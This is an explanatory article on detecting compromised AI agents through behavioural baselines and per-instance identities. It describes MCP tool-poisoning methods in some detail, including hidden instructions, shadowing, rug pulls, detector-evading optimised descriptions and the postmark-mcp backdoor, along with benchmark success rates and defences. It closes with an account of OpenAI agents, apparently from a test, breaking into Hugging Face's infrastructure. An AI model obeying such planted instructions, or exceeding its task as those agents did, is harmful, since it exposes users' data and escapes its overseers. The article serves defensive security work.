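# Detecting compromised AI agents with behavioural baselines and unique agent identities

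## Agents, tool servers and the idea of a behavioural baseline

Behavioural baselining is a way to detect that an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. It compares what a running agent does with a statistical record of normal behaviour, drawn either from that agent's own past or from other agents with the same job, and raises an alert when the two diverge. Security teams have long monitored employees' accounts and company servers this way. The method is particularly attractive for AI agents because an attacker who redirects one often does not need to steal a password or exceed a permission. The agent already holds valid credentials and may already make the calls the attacker wants, so a system that checks only credentials and permissions may find nothing wrong. Baselining works only if whoever reads the log can tell one running agent from another.

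### The agent loop

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and act on the results. A tool is any function outside the model, such as a database query, a web request or a payment. Researchers agree on little else. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 deployed systems, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found definitions of "agent" nebulous and declined to add another. They selected systems by their autonomy, the complexity of the goals they could pursue, their direct interaction with an environment and their generality. In practice, a system had to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own and have write access to a computer, which excluded chatbots that only converse.

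*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the outcome and repeating. Suppose someone asks an agent to report on unpaid invoices. The model works out that it needs the list of invoices and calls a tool to read it. The result is missing a supplier's name, so the model makes a second call, which nobody specified in advance, to a tool that looks up the supplier. It then writes a summary, sends it and stops.

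The model produces only text. Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the software that turns this text into actions and turns the outcomes back into text for the model. They use "scaffold" for the additional software that supplies particular tools, memory and services. When a model "reads a file", it writes a structured request and the surrounding software opens the file. That software usually also holds the keys and passwords.

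Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, a proposal for detecting abnormal agent behaviour, put the loop into notation. Before step *t* the agent has a history of actions *a* and observations *o*:

*h*ₜ = (*a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁)

and its next action is

*a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ, *G*, *T*)

where *G* is the goal, *T* is the set of available tools and π, the policy, stands for however the agent gets from these to an action. Every earlier observation sits inside *h*ₜ and can affect what happens next. If a tool returns a sentence that an attacker wrote, that sentence enters the calculation by the same route as a correct invoice total. The ordered record of tool calls and results in one run is the trace. Liu and colleagues collect traces at a gateway, a relay point between the agent and its tools, which means that they need no access to the agent's prompts or to the model's reasoning.

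### One exchange with a tool server

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported in its July 2026 release announcement that its main software kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month. Downloads include repeated automatic installations, so this figure doesn't measure the number of users or agents. The supply of tools has also grown. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

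A tool server is a program that describes its tools to agents and carries out their calls. The application that contains the agent (the "host" in MCP's documentation) connects to each tool server through a component called a client. A tool server on the user's machine typically serves one client, while a remote server typically serves many.

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives an example exchange in which the client sends a `tools/list` request and the server replies with each tool's name, a plain-language description and a specification of the arguments it accepts. One tool, `weather_current`, is described as providing current weather for any location worldwide, and takes a location and a choice of units. The host gathers the entries from all its connected servers and places them in the model's context, the text the model reads before producing its next output.

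The model now has the user's question and the tool descriptions in its context. If the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model produces a call to `weather_current` with the city and "imperial" as arguments. The host intercepts this text and passes it to the right client, which sends the server a `tools/call` request. The server runs the tool and returns the result, 68°F and partly cloudy. The host adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again, and the model either replies to the user or makes another tool call.

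Some hosts ask the user to approve a tool call before sending it. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, in *Tools* (2026), that a human always be able to refuse a call, but the protocol does not enforce this. Beretta, Carlock and Pease observe in *MCP Tools*, an analysis from the software company Elastic, that people who use agents now tend to accept tool calls wholesale. An agent that works through invoices overnight may have nobody available to approve its calls.

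The tool description is the weak point in the exchange. The server's operator writes it, and the model reads it alongside the user's instructions. Beretta and colleagues note that applications often hide it from the user. A server can therefore influence an agent before the agent calls any of its tools. Tool poisoning exploits this by placing hidden instructions in a description. A server may also change its tool list, including the descriptions, over time. A client can subscribe to notices of such changes, but the protocol does not guarantee that every notice will arrive.

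### Definition, instance, session and credential

A hypothetical company uses an agent to track its invoices. Its engineers have written one agent definition, which specifies a model, a set of instructions and a list of tools. They have started 50 agent instances from that definition, each a running copy with its own start and shutdown. An instance works in sessions, and each session is one connected piece of work, such as a conversation or a batch of invoices. All 50 instances use the same credential to access the invoice system, an API key (a secret string that a program sends with its requests to show that it may make them).

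Logs often merge these four things. The difference between them becomes clear when an analyst finds two log entries with the same value in a field and wants to know what the entries have in common.

| If two entries share the same… | …they come from |
|---|---|
| Agent definition | copies of the same agent, possibly different copies |
| Agent instance | the same running copy |
| Session | the same piece of work |
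| Credential | anyone or anything that holds the key |

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, draw similar lines between the model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. They point out that one configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. An identifier for the model cannot distinguish them. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes a model hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's files, as a "partial identifier" because it groups agents that run the same release but cannot tell one instance from another. All 50 instances in the invoice company would have the same hash.

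Standard logging tools leave the same gap. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provide fields for an agent's ID, name and version and for the conversation it is taking part in, but none of these fields is defined as identifying a single running copy of the agent. A company could follow the conventions and still give every running copy the same agent ID.

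MCP used to include a session identifier, but the July 2026 version removed it. Each request now stands alone, so any copy of a server can handle it, which developers running MCP at scale had asked for. A request can still include the name and version of the client software. However, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the sender reports these details itself, the protocol does not verify them, and nobody should base security decisions on them. A server cannot use the connection to identify a session either, because one connection may carry unrelated requests. If a remote tool server receives two reads from the invoice company, it therefore cannot tell from MCP's own fields whether the same instance made both. MCP does reserve optional fields for tracing identifiers, which a company can fill in.

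Surapani and colleagues observe that the actor choosing an action, the user who requested the task, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be different. The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts, here the company. (Surapani and colleagues also use the word for agents and tools.) *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for unique, verifiable identifiers so that investigators can establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. The invoice company's API key identifies the company and a set of permissions, but not which agent acted.

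### What counts as a compromised agent

A compromised agent is one whose actions an attacker directs. The attacker may work through the agent's inputs, such as instructions buried in an email the agent reads, or through its tools, such as a poisoned tool description or a doctored result. The attacker may also alter the software around the model, or steal the agent's credentials and make calls that appear in the log as the agent's own. Otsuka and colleagues stress that attackers can inject instructions, steal credentials and abuse tools without changing the underlying model, so confirming that the model's files are intact does not rule out a compromise.

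Access controls can also miss a redirected agent. Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorisation, which determines whether the call is allowed. The agent can pass both checks because its key is genuine and a permission to read invoices, for example, does not usually depend on why the agent is reading them. Surapani and colleagues want systems to check the purpose as well, by confirming at each call that the right principal has authorised this particular action for this particular task. They find that few documented deployments can reliably trace every consequential action to a human principal, keep it within what that person delegated and let the person contest it afterwards.

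Agents also fail without an attacker. Reid and colleagues describe agents fabricating answers, losing track of long tasks and reacting to small changes of wording. An agent may also overstep its instructions while pursuing its assigned task. These failures are not compromise, however much damage they do. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. In one case, a tool wrongly matches "cough" to psychiatry, and the agent sends the patient there. In the other, a tool's output contains a hidden instruction to ignore earlier commands. The agent acts on a bad observation in both cases, but someone planted it deliberately only in the second.

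A trace may not reveal whether odd behaviour comes from a coding fault or an attack. Some odd-looking behaviour is even part of the design. When a tool call fails because of, say, a badly formatted date, MCP's specification recommends showing the error to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. An invoice agent with a faulty date setting might read the same records repeatedly without having been compromised. A monitor can detect this departure from normal, but someone still has to find the cause, because a coding fault needs a repair, while an attack may require revoking keys and disconnecting a tool server.

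### The behavioural baseline

An agent's behavioural baseline is a statistical description of which tools it normally calls, how often, in what order and with what arguments. Monitoring software compares new behaviour with the baseline and produces a deviation score, which measures how unlikely an action or a whole trace is under that baseline. The baseline has to be statistical because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, the same model can give different outputs for identical inputs, so an analyst cannot replay a run and expect an exact match. The software may compare an instance with its own past or with a peer group, meaning a set of instances with the same job. Banks use the same principle to detect unusual card payments, by keeping a record of where, when and how much each customer normally spends. If someone uses a card to buy three laptops in a city the customer has never visited, the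 payment is so unlikely given that record that the bank holds it and contacts the customer, even though the card is genuine, the PIN is correct and the account holds enough money. The bank also has the advantage of a separate card for each customer, which the operator of many agents may lack.

At the invoice company, each of the 50 instances reads the unpaid invoices about 4 times an hour and sends summaries to the finance team. An attacker then redirects one instance, which continues its normal work and makes 8 extra reads an hour. The extra reads go to the same invoice system under the same API key, which permits them. The other 49 instances behave as before.

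## How a poisoned or compromised tool server redirects an agent

The extra reads at the invoice company could start with a few sentences in a tool description. These descriptions go straight into the model's context, so an attacker does not need access to the company's computers. The attacker can publish a tool server that the company installs, or take over one it already uses. The security company Invariant Labs described the problem in April 2025, and *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) credits Invariant Labs with naming three variants: hidden instructions, tool shadowing (a description that interferes with a different tool) and rug pulls (a description that changes after approval). In a fourth variant, the attacker leaves the description alone and changes the server's code or the results it returns.

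### What each route changes and what a log shows

The attacker's simplest route is to add an instruction to an otherwise ordinary tool description. A currency converter's description, for example, might include an instruction to read a particular file before every conversion. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *MCPTox* that effective instructions have three parts: a condition for when to act, the action itself and a plausible reason for it, such as a security check. The model receives the whole description and has no reliable way to distinguish the attacker's instruction from genuine usage notes. The user may not see the instruction even if the application shows the full description, because some Unicode characters reach the model but are invisible on screen. The log shows a permitted tool reading a file, perhaps followed by a web request, but doesn't record which text prompted either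 call.

A poisoned description can also change how the agent uses a tool on a different, honest server. Suppose the attacker's description claims that all outgoing mail has to pass through a certain address for compliance reasons. When the user asks the agent to email a colleague, the model calls the genuine email tool and fills in the attacker's address. The user sees the agent doing roughly what it was told to do. The log contains one call to an approved tool, with an unfamiliar recipient. The poisoned tool does not appear in the log at all, because the agent never called it, so an investigator who examines only the tools in the trace will look at the wrong server. (If the agents share a key, the investigator may not know which of them sent the message either.)

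In a rug pull, the server provides a harmless tool description until the user or the security team approves it, then switches to a poisoned one. The model treats the new description the same way as the old one. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, reports that current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reproduced the switch with a standard server kit. The second request for the tool list returned an altered description, with no protocol signal that it had changed. Unless the company keeps a copy of each tool list, its log will show the agent's new behaviour but not the text that caused it.

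In the last route, an attacker controls a server's results or code. A doctored result can contain instructions, which the model reads just before it chooses its next action. The user usually sees only the final answer, but a log that keeps full results will contain the attacker's text. Altered code is harder to find because the agent's trace may be identical to one from an uncompromised server. The tool's description stays the same, the agent makes the correct call, and the server returns a normal-looking result while also doing something nobody asked for.

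### A real case and a reference scenario

An attacker used this last route in September 2025 with postmark-mcp, a tool server on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The package let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Postmark, which was not involved, said in a statement that someone had impersonated it, built trust over 15 versions and then added a backdoor in version 1.0.16 that sent a blind copy of each email to an outside server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, lists the same version.

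The attacker built trust quickly. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the first version to September 15, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the malicious one to September 17. The attacker needed to add only one line, which blind-copies an outside address after the agent has called the email tool. In the server code that Snyk published, the tool accepts a recipient, a subject, a body and some optional fields, none of which is for blind copies. The server returns a confirmation with the message ID, the intended recipient and the subject. An analyst reading the agent's trace would see the right email going to the right person, and would have to check the mail provider's records to discover the copy.

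The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi, the security company that found the backdoor, estimated that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day to the attacker. It assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each user sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi calls the figures guesses, and it sells a product that blocks such packages. Installed copies of postmark-mcp kept running after the package was removed from npm.

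In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a reference scenario in which a rug pull affects a finance department. The Hacker News (2026) likewise notes that the example shows a pattern and does not report a named victim. A finance team builds an agent with three tools, one of which is an outside service that checks suppliers' bank details. The service's owner within the team approves it without a security review. A later update changes the tool's description but not its name or visible summary. The new description includes an instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to the agent's next call, supposedly to help detect fraud. An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent gathers the invoices using the analyst's permissions and sends the summary to the approved service, which returns a plausible answer and passes the data to the attacker.

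Microsoft says that default settings may raise no alert, since the agent is allowed to take each of these steps. But the trace shows that a question about one supplier led to a query for thirty invoices, and that the call to the outside service carried a parameter that earlier calls lacked. Microsoft recommends recording normal agent behaviour so that changes like these trigger an alert. Such a record would have been little use against postmark-mcp, where the agent's calls did not change.

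### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

MCPTox was the first large test of tool poisoning. Wang and colleagues took 45 live MCP servers with 353 genuine tools and used language models to help write poisoned tools to go with them. In each case they put the poisoned description into the model's instructions beside the server's real tools, gave the model a harmless request and recorded which calls it produced. They counted a success only if the model used a genuine tool to carry out the hidden instruction. (The abstract gives 1,348 cases, but the paper's table of attack types adds up to 1,497.)

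Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate at 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9% and Microsoft's Phi-4 at 70.2%. The rate was 61.8% for GPT-4o-mini, 59.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Alibaba's Qwen3-14b had the lowest rate, 5.1%, with its reasoning mode off. A low rate did not mean that a model had recognised the attack, since even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often more vulnerable, which they put down to better instruction-following. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3-8b, for instance, raised the rate from 14.0% to 41.8%.

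Attacks that altered an argument in a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, succeeded most often, in 46.7% of cases. Attacks that made the agent call an unrelated tool succeeded in 36.7% of cases when the user had asked for the poisoned tool's apparent function, and in 26.7% when the user had asked for something else. In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues counted these as failures because the call would be conspicuous, so the success rates exclude some cases in which the agent barely resisted the attack.

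Ordinary prompt-injection text, which is normally placed in content the agent retrieves, such as a web page or an email, almost never worked in a tool description. Wang and colleagues took instructions from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark of attacks through tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8b they succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning on and never with it off. Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, a tool result is the newest text in the context when the model picks its next step, whereas a description is one of many that the model received before the user's request. Second, the InjecAgent text named an action without saying when to perform it, so nothing in the user's request triggered it. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it used only one small model. In a further test, which fits the second explanation, adding stock phrases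 that tell the model to ignore earlier instructions raised the success of the purpose-written descriptions by only 2.0% to 2.6%.

In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of poisoned tools meant to redirect an agent without being called. One language model drafts a tool description, a second plays the agent on a set of invented user requests, and a third judges whether the description looks malicious. A draft earns a point for each request where the agent calls the genuine tool that the attacker wants to misuse, and half a point if the agent calls the poisoned tool instead. If the third model flags the draft, it loses points equal to half the number of requests. The first model then revises the draft using the scores and the reasons given, usually for up to three rounds.

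Li and colleagues tested the automated descriptions on the 548 MCPTox cases of this type, in 12 model settings. The attack success rate was 84.2% on GPT-3.5-turbo, 82.9% on o1-mini and 78.4% on DeepSeek-V3, but only 7.4% on Qwen3-8b without reasoning. In eight settings, the automated descriptions beat the hand-written ones by more than 10 percentage points. The gain on GPT-3.5-turbo should be treated with caution, because Li and colleagues report 48.2% for the hand-written attacks on that model, while MCPTox's own table lists between 1.2% and 6.8% for the same type of attack.

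All of these are older models. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models, including several from 2026, between July 22 and 24, 2026. They ran each model through 12 agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools) and 45 attack scenarios. They let the tools run, planted a secret in the agent's files, and set up a server to record whether any data reached it. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs, and the success rate varied greatly between models.

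| Model | Successful attacks / valid runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 / 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 / 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 / 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 / 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 / 354 | 12.4% |
| GLM-5 | 129 / 530 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 / 533 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 / 533 | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 / 493 | 49.7% |

"Success" here includes calls that stole nothing. The secret reached the researchers' server in 255 runs, about 2.8% of the valid total. That is a minimum, because many of the other calls went to dummy tools that could not send data. The framework made little difference. Nine of the twelve had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none inspected the descriptions it passed on.

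The newest Claude models do much better than their predecessors, so the MCPTox finding that more capable models are more vulnerable no longer holds in general. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. In four of its ten failures, however, Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and still carried out the instruction. Results for other forms of prompt injection show a similar spread between companies. Schneier (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%.

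A model's percentage can vary widely between tests. DeepSeek-R1 followed 70.9% of the attacks in MCPTox and 3.6% of those in the July 2026 study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed 34.3% in MCPTox, but failed between 81% and 96% of the time in three risk categories of another benchmark, *When the Manual Lies* (2026). The tests differ in the wording of the attacks, the surrounding tools and the rule for counting a success. Shaikh and Montaruli add that their scenarios came from published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar attacks. An attacker who writes new text for a particular tool may succeed more often than the table suggests.

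Even a low success rate matters to a company with many agents. Suppose a poisoned description succeeds in 1.5% of runs, as in the Opus 4.8 result, and each of the invoice company's 50 instances reads it once. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.985⁵⁰, or about 53%. Real runs are not independent, because the instances share a model and a job, so a given description might redirect most of them or none.

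### Checks at the tool itself

The defence that needs the fewest resources is to scan tool descriptions for suspicious text before the model reads them. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for commands mentioning tools or web addresses, encoded text, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios. It flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers (7.2%), six of which merely contained advice to use a neighbouring tool. Some of the attacks it missed were in another language or read like company policy. Others arrived through tool results, which the scanner does not examine.

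Scanners that use a language model can judge meaning as well as patterns, but attackers can write text that is harder for them to detect. With o1-mini, the scanner AI-Infra-Guard flagged 17.2% of the hand-written MCPTox descriptions and 1.0% of the ones that Li and colleagues optimised. A stronger detector, Oracle, flagged 77.4% and 31.4% respectively.

*Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack developed without consulting any detector. Many earlier attacks can be recognised by their length and commanding tone. One method produced tool descriptions with a median of 304 tokens (word fragments), 40 times the length of harmless ones, and its success rate fell from 81.2% to 31% under a length limit. Dai and colleagues find the words in a genuine description that relate to the argument they want to control, and have a language model rewrite the text at those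 points. They test each version on an agent and revise it. The finished descriptions averaged 70 tokens and succeeded 95.32% of the time on one public benchmark. Filtering by five detectors did not change that rate.

A second check detects changes to a tool's description after approval. At approval, the client stores a hash of the description, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Whenever the server sends its tool list again, the client recomputes the hash and blocks the tool if the two differ. This catches a rug pull however well the attacker has disguised the new text. The hash must cover the description as well as the tool's name and argument specification, because an attacker can change the description alone, and the client must keep the hash between sessions. The scan in *Exposed by Design* (2026) is weaker because it compares tool lists only over a short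 period. It requests the list twice, 30 seconds apart or with a tool call in between, and reports any change that the server did not announce, so it would miss a change made a week later.

Hashing can't show that the approved text was safe. It also blocks every legitimate update until someone reviews it, and a hurried reviewer may approve a poisoned version. In July 2026, none of the 12 frameworks compared descriptions between listings. Shaikh and Montaruli reported these weaknesses to four organisations in five disclosures, all of which were rejected. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that hosts should protect against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted.

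Checking a hash of the tool description would also have missed postmark-mcp's malicious line, which was in the server's code rather than its description. A company that runs a server on its own machine can pin the package version as well, and anyone who had stayed on version 1.0.15 would have kept the clean code. A company can't do this with a remote server, whose operator can replace the code without the client seeing any difference.

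The third check looks inside the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MINDGUARD*, trace a tool call back to the text that influenced it. They use the model's attention weights, numbers that govern how strongly each earlier piece of text feeds into the next piece of output. MindGuard first marks where the user's request, each tool description and the new call sit in the context. It discards words that attract a lot of attention whatever the task, then adds up the squared attention weights between each source and the call. For each tool *s* that the agent did not call, it computes

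α = *w*(*s*) / (*w*(user's request) + *w*(called tool))

where *w* is the total for that source. MindGuard calculates this separately for the choice of tool and for the arguments, and flags the call if α exceeds a threshold. Suppose an agent reads a private file, and the totals are 0.6 for an uncalled currency converter, 0.3 for the user's request and 0.2 for the file reader. Then α is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. With a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard would block the call and name the currency converter as the source.

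On Qwen3-8b without reasoning, that threshold caught 91.2% of poisoned calls. It raised false alarms on 0.9% of normal calls made with a poisoned description in the context, and on none made with a clean context. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 caught 97.1% of poisoned calls but raised the false alarm rates to 13.1% and 1.5%, respectively. Both detection rates come from only 68 poisoned calls. Across all the models tested, MindGuard added less than a second to each call and correctly identified the tool responsible in 98.6% of the attacks it detected. This would help an investigator, because a trace of a shadowing attack doesn't show which tool was responsible.

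MindGuard needs access to the model's attention weights, which companies that rent a model through an API do not have. The tests covered only small open models from the Qwen, Phi, Mistral and Gemma families. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to influence a call without drawing attention, but they do not prove it.

The formula can also miss a poisoned description that corrupts calls to its own tool, because it treats the called tool's description as a legitimate influence, which makes α smaller. Microsoft's invoice scenario ends with such a call, though MindGuard might catch the earlier query for thirty invoices. Dai and colleagues' attack relies entirely on such calls. In the postmark-mcp case, MindGuard has no poisoned decision to trace, because the user's request and an unpoisoned description led the model to the correct call. Finding that backdoor requires evidence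 from outside the agent, such as the mail provider's log or a baseline of the server's own behaviour.

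## Why shared credentials hide a compromised agent

Because the invoice company's 50 instances share one API key, an analyst can count the reads in any hour but cannot tell which instance made each one. The redirected instance's 8 extra reads an hour are therefore hard to notice in the total.

### One redirected instance among 50

Suppose each instance makes reads independently, at a constant average rate of 4 an hour. Its hourly count then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random events like these. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so its standard deviation, the typical size of its random fluctuations, is the square root of the mean. For one instance, that is √4 = 2 reads.

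The redirected instance makes about 12 reads an hour. On its own record, the 8 extra reads are 4 standard deviations (8 / 2) above the mean. A normal instance would make 12 or more reads in only about one hour in 1,100, so an analyst seeing this count would have good reason to investigate.

In the pooled record, all 50 instances together average 200 reads an hour. The variances of independent counts also add, so the standard deviation is √200, or about 14.1. The 8 extra reads are now 8 / 14.1, or about 0.57 standard deviations. Even without an attack, roughly 30% of hours would have 208 reads or more.

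The rule holds for any number of instances. If each of *N* instances averages λ reads an hour, and an attacker adds δ reads to one of them, then

signal in the instance's own record = δ / √λ

signal in the pooled record = δ / √(*N*λ) = (1 / √*N*) × (δ / √λ)

Pooling *N* instances therefore divides the signal from one of them by √*N*. The log still contains the extra reads, but it also contains the random fluctuations of all the other instances. The divisor is about 7.1 for 50 instances and about 31.6 for 1,000. At 1,000 instances, the signal would fall to 0.13 standard deviations.

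An analyst could wait for more data, because over *T* hours the extra reads grow in proportion to *T* while the standard deviation grows only as √*T*. In the pooled record, the extra reads would take 50 hours to reach 4 standard deviations, and by then the attacker would have made 400 of them. The analyst would also need to know the normal total very precisely, because 8 extra reads an hour are only 4% of the usual 200, and a slightly busier week would look the same. If the workload of all 50 instances also rises and falls together, with a standard deviation of 10%, the hourly signal in the pooled record drops to about 0.33 standard deviations, while the signal in the compromised instance's own record barely changes, at 3.9.

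A drawback of separate records is that each of the 50 counts an hour could raise a false alarm. If the company investigated every count of 12 or more, its normal instances would trigger about one alarm a day. This company could manage that, but the number of false alarms grows with the number of instances.

Pooling does, however, make a widespread attack easier to detect. Suppose all 50 instances read the same poisoned tool description and each makes 8 extra reads. The total rises by 400, or about 28 standard deviations, which would be obvious in the pooled log. If *m* of the *N* instances are redirected, the pooled signal is *m*/√*N* times the signal in a single redirected instance's record. For this company, the pooled log becomes more sensitive than an individual record once the attacker controls eight instances.

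The analyst still can't tell from the pooled log where the problem is. Fifty instances making 8 extra reads each produce the same total as one instance making 400 extra reads. If all 50 are affected, the company should probably disconnect the tool server, whereas a single runaway instance can be stopped on its own. Comparing the instances with one another wouldn't reveal a change that affected all 50 in the same way, so the analyst would need each instance's earlier record.

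### Which agent acted, and on whose authority

In their August 2026 report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, Reid and colleagues distinguish causal attribution (identifying which agent caused an outcome) from principal attribution (identifying who authorised that agent to act). An organisation can succeed at one and fail at the other.

Causal attribution can fail because the records are incomplete or scattered among several agents. It can also fail when the records are complete but investigators can't pick out the decisive step. Sometimes no decisive step exists, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues conclude that investigators can then attribute the outcome only to the participating agents as a group.

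Principal attribution fails when investigators have found the agent but can't trace it to an accountable person or organisation. The agent may use a service account that several principals share or that has no specific owner. It may serve many users without recording who requested each task. Or the organisation may have given the agent an identity without linking it to an owner.

Reid and colleagues list shared credentials only under principal attribution, but at the invoice company the shared key causes both failures, because investigators can't tell from it which instance made a read or whose request that instance was working on.

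As a remedy, Reid and colleagues propose giving each agent instance, rather than each type of agent, an identifier linked to a named owner. They advise against running agents on shared credentials or those of the person they work for, and say mature standards already make this possible. They also suggest assigning responsibility in advance to system owners or to the people who approve an agent's actions. Someone would then be answerable even if investigators never found the instance at fault, although this would not help them stop it.

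### What links between records add

Investigators may be unable to explain an incident even when every log entry has an identifier. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of 3 to 11 agents working together on business tasks. The agents communicated through Agent2Agent (A2A), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) or the Bot Coordination Service (BCS). In each group, the attacker controlled one legitimate participant, which had valid credentials and did only what its role permitted.

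One finance task shows how such an attack works. A coordinating agent must find out whether a batch of payments has been approved, and a second agent then either holds the batch or prepares it for submission. The attacker's agent gives a misleading description of itself so that the coordinator asks it for the approval status. The second agent may check the false answer against the underlying records. If it accepts the answer instead, the log shows an agent preparing payments after another authenticated agent confirmed the approval.

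Liu and colleagues wrote 975 pairs of tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel. The tasks in each pair were identical except for the attacker's change. They ran every pair with three models: MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra. For each run in which an attack caused harm, they asked a language model to name the agent responsible. They gave the model each run twice with the same instructions, once with only the records that the protocol normally keeps, and once with additional records linking the choice of an agent to the message that agent delivered, the agent that relied on the message, and the result.

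Their measure, Audit-F1, combines precision, the share of the named agents that were really responsible, with recall, the share of the responsible agents that the model named:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the model names two agents and only one is responsible, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is about 67%. A score of 95.5% therefore doesn't quite mean that the model solved 95.5% of cases. Liu and colleagues averaged the scores over five types of attack on each protocol.

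| Protocol | What its own records cover | Audit-F1, own records | Audit-F1, links added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | Messages, tasks and changes of state | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| ANP | Identities, authentication and the status of calls | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| BCS | Session membership, routing and outputs | 69.0% | 92.6% |
| Average | | 29.7% | 95.5% |

ANP authenticates every participant, and its records are good evidence of who connected to whom. But they don't link a request and its result to the agent that relied on them or to what happened next, and the model never identified the culprit. BCS did much better because a central coordinator keeps track of sessions and routes, but it scored only 11.1% on attacks where the wrong participant took on a role. Its records showed that the participant belonged to the session, but not how it had been chosen or whether it was authorised for that role.

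These scores measure attribution after somebody has noticed the harm. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the extra records would help an analyst notice an attack, or how often the model would flag an agent in a harmless run. Every participant also had its own identity, so the experiment doesn't measure how much worse attribution would be with a shared key. The scores are probably higher than a company would achieve against an unfamiliar attack, because the extra records follow the same chain of steps that Liu and colleagues used to define their attacks.

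### The Hugging Face intrusion

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that somebody else's autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring software had used a language model to sort security signals, and the correlation between those signals exposed the intrusion. The company then had to attribute the attack. Within hours, its own analysis agents had used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct a timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys.

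Hugging Face did not know where the agents came from or which model they ran on. It could not even tell whether the model was a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. It described thousands of actions spread across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" (isolated environments). Each action left evidence of what had happened, but none of it identified the owner.

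*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face grouped about 17,600 recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters. The company recovered the actions from logs in a code sandbox that the agents had used and matched them with its own platform's records. The clusters do not correspond to individual agents. The count of agents came from METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, which reviewed the incident with OpenAI's cooperation. METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, where earlier accounts had assumed one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

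The agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI did not know this either when Hugging Face announced the intrusion. In its technical report, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity in its research systems led OpenAI to investigate a cybersecurity test it was running on its own models. Nothing at that point suggested a connection with Hugging Face.

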